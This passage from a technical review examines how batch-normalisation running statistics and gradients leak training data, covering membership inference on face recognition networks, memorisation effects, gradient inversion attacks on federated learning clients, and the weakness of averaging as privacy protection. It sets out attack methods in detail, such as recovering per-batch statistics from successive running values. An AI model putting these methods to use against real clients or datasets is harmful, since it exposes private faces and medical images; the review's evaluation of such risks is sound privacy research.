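where v̄′ holds the channel averages of the mirrored copy. The last part does not contain the running mean u. It measures how differently the network responds to a photograph and its mirror image. Networks can be more consistent on images they trained on, and an earlier membership test called EncoderMI relies on this. The same effect might explain much of the rise from about 77% to 92%.

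Another result from Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. When the target model had trained on randomly mirrored photographs, the rate with a mirrored copy rose to about 97%, while the rate without one fell slightly. They did not test the last part of the distance alone or replace the running means with averages from unseen faces, either of which would show how much the stored values matter.

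The choice of non-members is a bigger problem for the first experiment, because Huang and colleagues do not say where those images came from. If the network was trained on all of CASIA-WebFace, they must have come from another collection, perhaps with different lighting, cropping or image quality. Running statistics can reveal such differences. Haroush and colleagues used them to separate small photographs of objects from house numbers.

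Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*, measured how misleading such differences can be. They trained 180 networks on photographs of between 1,000 and about 206,000 people from one collection, then tested whether a person's photographs had more similar embeddings if that person was in the training set. They report the AUC, which is how often the member gets the higher score when one member and one non-member are drawn at random. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

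When the training set contained 100,000 people and the non-members came from the same collection, the AUC was about 0.71, which is 0.21 above chance. Öztürk and Marcel used matched datasets to estimate the effect of photographic differences. Adding profile views to frontal photographs of the same 500 people was equivalent to raising this AUC by 0.26, and degrading the image quality was equivalent to raising it by 0.22. A difference in pose or sharpness can therefore be mistaken for membership, with an effect as large as that of training.

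The second experiment of Huang and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because members and non-members came from the same collection. An attack using only mean distances was correct 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% in the first experiment. Removing differences between collections may explain some of the drop, but the attacker also knew less and the dataset was larger. It is also unclear whether the researchers divided the collection by photograph or by person. If they divided it by person, the test may have detected whether someone's face was in the training data rather than whether a particular picture was.

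The size of the training set matters too. Öztürk and Marcel obtained these results with their largest convolutional network, using ArcFace and non-members from the same collection:

| People in training | Best single measure (AUC) | Four measures combined (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

A small vision transformer showed the same trend. None of these measures uses running statistics, so those statistics are not needed to tell who was in a face recognition network's training set.

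Öztürk and Marcel list three other studies that test membership from a network's internal values, but describe only Huang and colleagues' work as using batch-normalisation statistics, so the result still lacks a clear replication. One of the other studies, MINT, trained a classifier directly on activations and reached up to 90% accuracy on three face networks, which again suggests that the running means are not essential. Outside face recognition, *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that tests based on intermediate-layer outputs were generally little better than guessing.

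### Whether internal access adds anything to the loss

There is also a theoretical argument that a network's internal values should not help. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, compared an attacker who has all the parameters (white-box access) with one who can only learn the loss on a given example. They assumed that training is random and produces parameters θ with probability proportional to

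exp(−(1/T) × total training loss of θ)

where the temperature T sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, the best possible membership test depends on the parameters only through the example's loss. If the other training examples are known, the probability of membership is

1 / (1 + e^−s), with s = (τ − ℓ)/T + ln(λ/(1 − λ))

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the example, λ is the share of candidates that are members, and τ is roughly the loss that models trained without the example would have on it. When the other examples are unknown, the test averages this probability over the possibilities.

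Suppose T = 1 and half the candidates are members. A photograph with a loss of 0.5 has an 82% probability of membership if models that never saw it typically have a loss of 2.0. If their typical loss is 0.6, the photograph is easy to classify even without training on it, and the probability is only 52%. A good test therefore has to account for how difficult each example is.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption behind this result, which is that training uses carefully chosen noise and steps that shrink towards zero. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of fairly large steps. They derive a different distribution for the parameters it produces, and under that distribution the best test also needs the example's gradient and the curvature of the loss. Their derivation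 assumes, among other things, that the loss is close to quadratic near the end of training and that removing one example does not change the curvature of the loss.

Their test, the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA), estimates how far an example would shift the parameters and whether the other training data would shift them in the same direction. They compared it with the loss alone and with LiRA, a leading test that uses only model outputs but compares them with those of 127 other trained models:

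| Dataset | Loss alone (AUC) | LiRA (AUC) | IHA (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |

IHA requires access to every other training record, and its performance drops severely without them. Suri and colleagues therefore also ran a test that had access to those records but used only the model's loss. On a smaller version of the shopping data, that test had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA, so access to the parameters seems to have helped. But these networks had at most a few small layers, and computing the curvature exactly is impractical for a large image model. The method is also intended for auditors who already have the training data.

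Neither theory shows whether running statistics help. Sablayrolles and colleagues consider parameters trained to reduce the loss, whereas running statistics are averages of activations. Their theory also assumes that the attacker can compute the loss, which is impossible for a face network without its classification layer. Suri and colleagues show that gradients and curvature can be useful, but did not test running statistics.

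More recent experiments on image classifiers give mixed results. Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, start from noise and optimise it until a network's activations match those produced by the photograph in question. This resembles DeepInversion, but the target is one image's activations instead of stored averages. They then apply an existing gradient-based test to the synthetic image. On CIFAR-10, with non-members from the same dataset, they compared this with four earlier white-box tests:

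| Network | Best earlier test (AUC) | LeakBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-4, a small vision transformer | 0.534 | 0.811 |
| AlexNet | 0.578 | 0.885 |
| DenseNet | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.586 | 0.530 |

LeakBoost worked best on AlexNet and vision transformers, which in their standard forms do not use batch normalisation and so have no running statistics to read. ResNet-18 and DenseNet normally do use it. Kravchik Taub and colleagues tuned LeakBoost on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members for each network, which an outsider would not normally have.

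### How batch normalisation affects memorisation

Batch normalisation can also make membership easier to detect by changing what a network learns. Doan and colleagues trained LeNet, DenseNet and three ResNets on four datasets of small images, with and without batch normalisation, and measured how well each network memorised unusual examples. In their main experiment, they gave 5% to 30% of the training images a random wrong label. No general rule connects these images to their labels, so a network can only learn them one by one.

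Doan and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation learned the wrong labels faster and more completely, even when compared with other networks at the same number of training steps, the same test loss or the same accuracy. Results were similar for images from a different dataset, which the networks with batch normalisation fitted perfectly and the others fitted about three percentage points less well. They also trained models on different subsets of the data and compared those trained with a mislabelled image to those trained without it. Including the image changed the model's output more when the network had batch normalisation.

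They then ran LiRA on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 32 shadow models:

| Training data | Increase in AUC with batch normalisation |
|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 | At least 0.01 |
| 1% of images from another dataset | At least 0.03 on average |
| 5% of images from another dataset | At least 0.04 on average |
| 1% or 5% of labels changed | About 0.05 |

A gap remained when the two kinds of network had the same accuracy on normal images. However, the increase on unaltered data is small, and the training conditions favoured memorisation. The networks were trained for 200 passes through the data without data augmentation or dropout, which are both commonly used to reduce memorisation.

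These results show how the layer affects training, not what someone can learn from its running statistics, which LiRA does not use. Group, instance and layer normalisation also increased memorisation in ResNets, even though layer normalisation keeps no running statistics. When 5% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a vision transformer learned 99.9% of the wrong labels with layer normalisation and 21.2% without it. Deleting the running statistics from a finished model would therefore not remove what its weights have memorised.

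### The amplification factor

Doan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network that has one channel and two classes. They consider a batch in which the network already classifies every image correctly except for one outlier. The outlier's margin is how strongly the network favours the label it was given, so for a wrongly labelled image, a growing margin means memorisation. They calculate how much one training step increases this margin with batch normalisation, compared with the same step without it:

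A = (γ/σ)² × κ²

Here γ is the layer's learned scale and σ is the channel's standard deviation over the batch. Dividing by a small σ makes the output more sensitive to the filter. The ratio is squared because this sensitivity affects both the gradient and the new output that the changed filter produces.

The factor κ reduces the effect, because the outlier also shifts the batch mean and standard deviation. If the outlier has little in common with the other images and their contribution is negligible, then

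κ = 1 − (1 + t²)/B

for an outlier t standard deviations from the mean in a batch of B images. Suppose γ = 1, σ = 0.5, t = 5 and B = 256. Then κ = 0.898 and A = 4 × 0.807 = 3.2, so one step increases the outlier's margin 3.2 times as much as it would without batch normalisation. With σ = 2, A would be 0.2, and the layer would slow memorisation down.

The explanation therefore depends on γ being large relative to σ, and Doan and colleagues argue that outliers cause this. An outlier that the network has not yet learned pushes γ upwards in proportion to its distance t but has little effect on σ, which mostly reflects ordinary images. In the example above, the outlier accounts for only 9.8% of the batch variance. The larger γ then helps the network learn the outlier faster. In LeNet, they found ratios of γ to σ well above 1 in every batch-normalisation layer.

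The ratio γ/σ is not a reliable measure on its own. Doubling every weight in a filter also doubles σ, which halves the ratio, but batch normalisation cancels the change, so the network's outputs stay practically the same. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this and instead compare matched networks and check whether the ratio rises with the share of wrong labels.

### Limiting the ratio during training

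Their proposed remedy, BNReg, adds a penalty on the ratio to the training loss:

α × classification loss + (1 − α) × Σ log((γ/σ)²)

The sum covers the batch-normalisation layers, and a smaller α puts more weight on the penalty. In tests, BNReg reduced the share of wrong labels that the network learned, from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed near 100%. On LeNet, BNReg also reduced the success of membership inference more than removing batch normalisation did. If α is too small, the network learns less of what it should.

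The penalty has the same weakness as the ratio, because a network can lower it by enlarging its filters without changing its outputs. Larger filters also change direction more slowly under batch normalisation, so slower learning might account for some of the penalty's benefit. To separate the two effects, Doan and colleagues would need to hold filter size constant while varying the penalty.

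## Running statistics shared in federated learning

Those tests all examine a finished network. In federated learning, a server may receive the running statistics after every round of training, when they have been updated on only a few images since the previous round.

In each round, the server sends the current network to the participants, called clients, and then averages their updates into a new network. In the simplest version, a client processes one batch and returns the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. In federated averaging, a client takes several training steps and returns the total change in its weights.

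Studies of gradient inversion usually assume an honest-but-curious server. Such a server follows the agreed procedure and doesn't tamper with the network, but its operator tries to reconstruct the clients' images from the updates. The operator knows the network's weights and sees each client's update separately.

### Matching a gradient

An image can be recovered from the gradient of a fully connected layer that takes its pixels as input. Each neuron multiplies the pixel values by its weights, sums the results and adds a bias. For a single image, the gradient of the weights is δ times the pixel values and the gradient of the bias is δ, where δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. If the pixels are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and δ is −0.3, the client sends −0.06, −0.24 and −0.15 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives the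 pixels exactly.

A convolutional layer doesn't allow this, because each filter's gradient adds up contributions from every position in the grid. The attacker therefore searches for images that would have produced the same gradient:

minimise d(∇L(x̂, y), g) over x̂

Here g is the client's gradient, ∇L(x̂, y) is the gradient that trial images x̂ with labels y would produce, and d measures the difference between the two gradients. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels, as in DeepInversion, but its target comes from one batch rather than a whole training set.

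An attacker who already has candidate images can skip the search and perform membership inference instead of reconstruction. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker only needs to compute the gradient for each candidate and see which gradient matches the client's.

### GradInversion

Gradient matching alone works poorly on large networks because many different batches produce similar gradients. GradInversion, introduced in *See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021), adds DeepInversion's image prior and statistic-matching loss to narrow down the possible batches.

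The method first recovers the labels from the gradient of the classification layer. For a single image, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is the predicted probability of that class, so only the correct class has a negative derivative. The gradient for a batch combines the contributions of all its images, but the method still recovered 99.6% of labels for batches of 8 ImageNet training images and 97.9% for batches of 96, provided that no two images in a batch had the same label.

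GradInversion then runs the search from several random starting points at once. A convolutional network responds similarly when an object moves slightly, so each run may put the object in a different place. The method aligns the results, averages them, and penalises each run for departing from the average.

Yin, Mallya and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with batches of eight ImageNet photographs. They measured the difference from the originals with LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features and is lower for closer matches:

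| Terms used in the search | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| None (noise) | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching | 0.919 |
| The same with image prior and statistic matching | 0.655 |
| The same with agreement between runs | 0.484 |

These results require the client to send the exact statistics of its batch along with the gradient. With the network's ordinary running statistics as targets instead, the complete GradInversion method scored 0.633, compared with 0.728 for DeepInversion, which doesn't use the gradient. Knowing the batch's exact statistics therefore accounted for more than half of GradInversion's advantage over DeepInversion.

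They also checked whether each reconstruction was closer to its own original than to other images, as measured by network features. With 48 images in a batch, about 28% passed. The share nearly doubled for images that produce unusually large gradients. The strength of this result depends on the other images in the comparison. If these were only the 240 test photographs, drawn at random from 1,000 classes, most originals would be the only image of their class, so a generic picture of the right class might pass.

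### From two running values to one batch

A client need not send its batch statistics separately for the server to obtain them. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, calculate them by rearranging the update rule for running values. The server knows the old value, because it sent that value to the client at the start of the round. With a momentum of 0.1, this gives

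batch mean = (new − 0.9 × old) / 0.1

If a channel's running mean was 0.50 and the client returns 0.53, the batch mean was (0.53 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 0.80.

The variance needs a small correction. PyTorch divides by the number of activations n when it normalises a batch, but by n − 1 when it updates the running variance. The variance used for normalising is therefore

batch variance = ((n − 1) / n) × (new − 0.9 × old) / 0.1

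Suppose one training step with a momentum of 0.1 raises a channel's running variance from 1.00 to 1.10. The batch variance recovered from this update is (1.10 − 0.9 × 1.00) / 0.1 = 2.00. This is the unbiased estimate, and multiplying it by (n − 1)/n gives the variance used for normalisation, where n is the number of values in the channel across the batch. For one image and a 4 × 4 channel, n is 16 and the corrected variance is 1.875. For a 112 × 112 channel, the correction is negligible.

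This works only if the client took a single training step. After three steps with batch means b₁, b₂ and b₃, the client returns

new = 0.729 × old + 0.081b₁ + 0.09b₂ + 0.1b₃

The server can subtract the first term, but that leaves one weighted sum of three unknown batch means. With an old value of 0.50 and batch means of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50, the client returns 0.4973 and the server finds a weighted sum of 0.1328. Three batches that each had a mean of 0.49 would give the same sum. The network's weights also change between steps, so each batch mean comes from a slightly different network.

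Batch statistics help the search because normalisation in training mode removes them from the values passed to later layers. For example, activations of 1 and 3 normalise to −1 and 1, and so do 10 and 30. The later layers receive identical values in both cases, so their gradients lack the information that the batch mean and variance provide.

A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 normalised channels, with a mean and a variance for each, so the server would obtain 9,600 numbers about the image in a batch of one. The server could also use these numbers to confirm that a candidate image was the one in the batch, if the client had not cropped or altered it before training.

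According to *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021), the server collects running statistics with every gradient in some federated systems but not in others. Clients can also keep these statistics local.

### What earlier attacks had assumed

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues reconstructed a single ImageNet photograph from a gradient, which made the threat look serious for realistic images. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the code for this attack gave the attacker the labels and exact batch statistics of the private images, neither of which federated learning requires clients to share.

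They then considered clients that share their running statistics only when training ends. The attacker has only these final values, which describe the whole training set. Normalising the trial images with them instead of the batch statistics gave poor reconstructions. Normalising the trial images with their own statistics, and using the final values only as targets in a statistic-matching loss, worked better.

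The table compares this better version with an attacker who has the exact batch statistics. The network was a ResNet-18, the images came from CIFAR-10, and both attackers knew the labels:

| Batch size | Measure | Exact batch statistics | Final running statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Average LPIPS | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 16 | Closest reconstruction | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 32 | Average LPIPS | 0.45 | 0.48 |
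| 32 | Closest reconstruction | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The averages differ only modestly, but the closest reconstructions become clearly worse, which matters more for privacy because one exposed image is already a breach. Batch size had a larger effect than either. For single images, with everything known, the average LPIPS was 0.19.

At ImageNet resolution, the attack produced a recognisable picture with the exact statistics and an unrecognisable one without them. This was tested on only one photograph, chosen because it was the easiest in the sample to reconstruct. Since the attack failed on that photograph without the exact statistics, it would probably fail on the others too, although a better attack might succeed.

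### Medical images and a head start

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) objected in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that several earlier attacks, including one on medical images, had assumed that clients train with fixed normalisation statistics, as in inference mode. Most real clients train in training mode, and Geiping and colleagues' attack failed against clients in this mode.

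Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore built an attack for clients that update their running statistics and send them to the server. The attack copies the client's network, including the updated statistics, and adds a loss that penalises differences between the trial images' statistics and those the client sent. The trial images start as the average of many chest X-rays from a separate public collection instead of as noise.

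They simulated nine hospitals training a ResNet-18 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image and took one training step per round. To judge the results, the researchers used SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and asked how much closer the reconstruction was to the original than the starting image had been:

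relative leakage = (SSIM of reconstruction − SSIM of starting image) / SSIM of starting image

The average X-ray already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the ninth hospital's image, so a reconstruction with the same score would reveal nothing about the patient.

Only the ninth hospital showed clear leakage. For the others, the reconstructions were generally further from the originals than the image the attack started from. Late in training, the reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays, but the researchers could not find any of them in the training set.

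The starting image improved the reconstruction from the ninth hospital. When the attack started from noise instead, it still recovered parts of the X-ray, but the anatomy did not fit together well. The attack failed without the running statistics. Larger batches and more local steps both weakened it. The extra steps did so partly by making the estimated statistics less accurate, as the weighted sum above would suggest. Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk, since few real clients would train on one image.

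### Testing a stronger attack

Valadi and colleagues began their study after a Swedish regulator's review raised the possibility of such attacks. They wanted to know whether attacks fail because the gradient lacks information or because the attacker is weak, so they first made the attack stronger.

Many earlier attacks on clients in training mode used the running statistics as targets without first recovering the batch statistics from them. At a momentum of 0.1, the value the server sent has 90% of the weight in each running statistic. In the example above, such an attack would use a target mean of 0.53 when the true batch mean was 0.80. Valadi and colleagues use the recovered batch statistics as targets instead.

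When a client withholds its running statistics, the attack uses a proxy. It passes other images through the network, records the mean and variance at each layer, and uses these as targets. The reported result comes from whichever of several proxy batches gives the best reconstruction. A real attacker could not choose the batch this way, because the choice requires comparing reconstructions with the original image, so the result is a generous estimate of what a proxy can do.

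They compared the three kinds of target on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using two versions of ResNet-18. One normalises activations before each convolution (pre-activation) and the other, which is the original design, normalises them afterwards (post-activation). The table gives SSIM:

| Target statistics | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered batch statistics | 0.054 | 0.041 |
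| Proxy from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Running statistics, unconverted | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The recovered statistics gave the best results in both networks, and even the proxy did better than the unconverted running values. But all the scores are very low, and SSIM separates success from failure poorly at this size, so Valadi and colleagues also looked at the images. Those from the pre-activation network showed recognisable content. Those from the post-activation network did not, even with the recovered statistics, so knowing the batch statistics exactly is evidently not enough on its own.

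The post-activation network became vulnerable when the client trained in inference mode. In this mode, each batch-normalisation layer scales and shifts the activations by fixed amounts, which makes the gradient easier to invert. In training mode, the amounts depend on the image the attacker is trying to reconstruct.

These results do not contradict the leak from the ninth hospital, which also used a ResNet-18 in training mode, because that hospital's batch held one image and these batches held 16.

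### Object detectors

Valadi and colleagues also devised a cheaper test that does not run the full attack. It follows a straight line from noise x₀ to the true image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx*

At points along the line, it compares a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. If one of the random steps reduces the gradient mismatch more, the attacker has no clear signal to follow there. A failure rate of 0 means the step towards the image always reduces the mismatch most, and a rate of 1 means it never does.

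They applied this test and the full attack to three object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture. YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet are convolutional, and DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Each client update came from a single photograph:

| Detector | Failure rate in training mode | Failure rate in inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
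| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The full attack failed in every case except YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, where it recovered faint but visible structure. Developers normally train this detector in training mode instead. The attack failed on RetinaNet and DETR even with the fixed batch-normalisation values that developers normally use when fine-tuning them.

For YOLOv8-nano, the gradient mismatch changed by only about one ten-billionth along the whole line. The attack produced a uniform image at ordinary numerical precision and worked only when the researchers doubled the precision. Insufficient precision could also explain some failed attacks in other studies.

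### Modern ImageNet networks

The last set of tests used five networks at their normal resolution of 224 × 224, again with a single photograph per batch and known labels. The attacker had proxy statistics:

| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Traces of colour |
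| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

With two photographs in the batch, even the Swin-T reconstruction was only noise. Swin-T and SwinV2-T both became fully vulnerable when the researchers adapted them to small CIFAR-10 images. Demonstrations on small images can therefore greatly overstate the risk to the same network at full size.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern configurations built for good performance. Their conclusion applies to image classification and detection with an honest-but-curious server, but not to attackers who have a learned image prior. It is stronger because most of the test conditions favoured the attacker. However, each setting used only one target, and they chose the ImageNet photograph because it was easy to reconstruct from Swin-T. They also warn that small convolutional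 networks for low-resolution medical images resemble the configurations that leaked.

The evidence on networks with batch normalisation is also incomplete, because the ImageNet tests used proxies rather than recovered batch statistics and did not include ResNet-50, on which GradInversion had succeeded. Valadi and colleagues describe GradInversion as an attack on clients in training mode, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that it assumed fixed statistics. Since the choice of mode decided the outcome for ResNet-18, testing ResNet-50 in both modes would help to settle the matter.

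### Borrowed statistics for transformers

A vision transformer has no running statistics to share, but an attacker can use those of a different network. *GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) adjusted trial images to match a transformer's gradient while bringing their statistics in a ResNet-50 closer to that network's running statistics. The ResNet-50 was trained on unlabelled images and had no part in the federated training.

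The search takes 120,000 steps. During the first half, it matches the gradient without the borrowed statistics, because using both from the start led to poor solutions. In the second half, it adds the statistic-matching loss and halves the weight of the gradient. Another penalty applies throughout. A transformer's gradient can match almost equally well when the patches are in the wrong order, so the method penalises abrupt changes of colour where two patches meet:

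patch penalty = Σ ‖pixels on one side of a border − pixels on the other side‖₂

With batches of eight ImageNet photographs, GradViT's reconstructions from ViT-B/16 were closer to the originals than GradInversion's from a ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that transformers leak more than convolutional networks. GradViT also recovered detailed faces from a face recognition transformer, using the same ResNet-50.

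The borrowed statistics describe what photographs are generally like and reveal nothing about the client, so any detail specific to the client's images has to come from the gradient. Recovered batch statistics, by contrast, reveal information about those images.

Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks like GradViT because the prior these attacks use contains information about the kind of data the client has, which a server in a privacy-sensitive project may lack. This reason is plausible for unusual medical scans but weak for ordinary photographs, since anyone can download a pretrained ResNet-50. The success with faces also suggests that the prior need not closely match the client's data. The paper's conclusion about transformers is therefore much narrower than the word "improbable" might suggest.

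The two studies also reached opposite results on ViT-B/16, and the prior may not be the only cause. GradViT ran for about twelve times as many steps as a typical attack by Valadi and colleagues and used the patch penalty. Since GradViT succeeded with eight images, a single image's gradient probably contains enough information to reconstruct the image, but ordinary gradient matching fails to extract it.

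### Attacks that need no batch normalisation

Some attacks use no normalisation statistics from any network. *APRIL* (2021) proves that an attacker can recover the input to a self-attention layer by solving linear equations, given the layer's gradients and the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. A transformer may reveal the gradient with respect to the input because it adds a learned position value to every token, so for a single image the position values and the tokens have the same gradient. The proof is for a plain self-attention layer, but standard vision transformers apply layer normalisation before self-attention.

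*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, November 2026) extends the division that recovers a single image from a fully connected layer. When the batch contains several images, the division gives a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to 1. Each neuron gives a different mixture, and with enough active neurons the mixtures confine the original images to a small set of possibilities. Bouros and Liavas add this constraint to gradient matching.

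The best version of Bouros and Liavas's attack reached an LPIPS of 0.092 with 128 images in the batch, on a network with three fully connected layers trained on small ImageNet pictures. The best earlier attack in the comparison scored 0.274. Large batches therefore don't guarantee safety in such a network, but developers rarely use such networks for photographs. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, the attack recovered only the features that enter the first fully connected layer. An older method did better on this network with batches of 64 or more when the attacker didn't know the labels or the number of images.

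*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a vision transformer that clients train with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The gradient then contains much less information, and the frozen position values give no clue to the order of the patches. In the attack, the server specifies a network with trainable position values in every layer, so clients send gradients for these too. The attack also restricts its search to images produced by a generator trained on similar images.

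With one image per update, the extra position values raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 10.1 decibels on CIFAR-10, 7.8 on faces and 11.7 on cars, compared with the same generator-based attack without them. A gain of 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold fall in the average squared pixel error. Badiya and colleagues call the server honest but curious because it announces the design and the added values improve the network's accuracy. Valadi and colleagues would not call it that, because their definition rules out changing the network to make it leak. A client that receives such a network cannot easily tell whether the extra values are there to improve accuracy or to leak data.

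## Whether stored statistics can identify a person

Gradient inversion in federated learning works best when an update comes from a single image. Statistics computed over a whole dataset seem much safer, and two research groups have made privacy claims that depend on that being true.

### Two claims of safety

Tong and colleagues, who store layer-input statistics from real images for continual learning, write that these values are "highly compressed" and "contain no identifiable information about the original data". They conclude that their method still counts as data-free. Their experiments measure accuracy and speed, but they don't try to use the stored values to work out whether an image was in the training set or what it looked like. None of their datasets has a class that corresponds to one person. The quoted claim covers only the layer-input statistics, although the method also stores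 class-wise feature statistics and a small network for each class.

Compression is a poor argument for anonymity. A passport number has about nine characters and identifies exactly one person.

The other claim concerns synthetic images. Soufleri, Saha and Roy (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, propose that owners of sensitive data, such as medical records, publish images synthesised from batch-normalisation statistics in place of the real ones. Their loss combines statistic matching with a class loss. They made 50,000 synthetic images from a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a new ResNet-20 on them from scratch:

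| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, 250 optimisation steps | 58.00% |
| Synthetic, 500 steps | 61.16% |
| Synthetic, 1,000 steps | 61.79% |
| Real | 92.69% |

Soufleri and colleagues judged privacy by how their images looked. More steps made the classes easier to recognise, and they concede that this trades some privacy for accuracy. But a more recognisable dog may not match any dog in the training set, and an image that looks like noise may still reveal private information. They mention earlier work that tested disguised images with membership inference and model inversion, but they ran neither attack on their own images.

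Their proposal does have one advantage. The synthetic images depend on the real ones only through the trained network, so they cannot reveal more than the network would. An owner who publishes only the images therefore discloses less than one who publishes the network.

### How much averaging protects

The case for both claims rests on averaging. In a running mean, the images in the latest batch share a weight equal to the momentum:

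weight of one image = momentum / batch size

With a momentum of 0.1, each image in the last batch has a weight of about 0.0004 in the running average if the batch size is 256, and 0.0125 if it is 8. In a plain average over n images, each image has a weight of 1/n, which is 0.00002 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Suppose a photograph's response in one channel is three standard deviations above that of a typical photograph. With a weight of 0.0004, it raises the running mean by about 0.0012 standard deviations. The random choice of images in recent batches moves that mean by about 0.014 standard deviations, which hides the photograph's effect. With batches of 8, the photograph's effect is 0.038 and the random variation is 0.081, so the two are much closer in size.

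A record contains thousands of channels, however, and someone who already has a photograph could add up its small effects across all of them. Suppose there are K channel means over n images, the channels vary independently, and the attacker knows what each mean would be for such images in general. The photograph's total effect, compared with the random variation, is then about

√(K/n)

The attacker can detect the photograph if the ratio is well above 1, but not if it is well below 1. For the 356,309 chest X-rays that Luo and colleagues used, a record that pooled over positions in a 12-block transformer would have 9,216 means and a ratio of 0.16. Keeping 197 positions separate would raise these to about 1.8 million means and a ratio of 2.3.

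Both ratios are too high for a real record, because channels overlap heavily and an attacker would rarely know the general means so precisely. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues ran such a test. The calculation does show that a long record is not necessarily safe just because each image has a tiny weight in it. It applies only to membership inference, since the attacker must already have the photograph.

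### Very few images

The formula for a running mean counts a single appearance of an image. In a small dataset, the same image comes back every few batches. If a network trains on 16 images and alternates between two batches of 8, an image in the last batch was also in the batch two steps earlier, the one four steps earlier, and so on. Its total weight is

0.0125 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.066

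This is close to the 1/16 it would have in a plain average. A hospital with 16 scans of a rare disease would therefore get little protection from averaging, whichever kind of record it kept.

A record computed from only one image describes that image alone, but an attacker may not be able to recover the image from it. A pooled record from a ViT-B/16 has about an eighth as many numbers as a 224 × 224 colour image, so many different images fit the same record. Most of them would not look like photographs, and an attacker with a good image prior could rule those out. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' federated experiment, which included a hospital with one X-ray, shows that single-image statistics can contribute to a reconstruction, but the attacker there also had the gradient.

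### One person per class

Averaging over more images usually hides each image better. But if all the images show the same person, it can reduce that person's privacy.

A face recognition network's features for one person vary somewhat with pose and lighting. Averaging the features from 50 photographs of one woman removes much of this variation and keeps what the photographs have in common, which is mainly her face. The average obscures the details of individual photographs but is a better template for recognising her than the features from a single photograph.

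Class-wise feature statistics include the average features of each class. If each class is a person, anyone with the network and the stored means can take a new photograph of someone, compute its features and find the nearest mean. A match would show that the person was probably in the training set, even if the file labelled the class only with a number. An attacker without a photograph could synthesise an image whose features match a stored mean, and the result might resemble the person.

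Layer-input statistics and running statistics are less likely to identify a person because they pool data from all classes. Pooling gives no protection if all the data come from one person. This would happen if a continual-learning system added one employee's face at a time and kept separate statistics for each task.

### Two successive releases

Suppose an organisation publishes the mean of a channel over n images, adds one image, and publishes the new mean. The total over n + 1 images minus the total over n images is the new image's value:

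x = (n + 1) × new mean − n × old mean

For example, if a channel's mean is 0.500 over 999 images and 0.502 after one more is added, the new image's channel average is 1,000 × 0.502 − 999 × 0.500 = 2.5. The new image has a weight of only 0.001 in the published mean, but the subtraction removes the contribution of the other 999.

The same method works for variances, because a variance plus the squared mean gives the average of the squared activations. If the variance was 1.000 before and 1.003596 afterwards, the new image contributes

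1,000 × (1.003596 + 0.502²) − 999 × (1.000 + 0.500²) = 6.85

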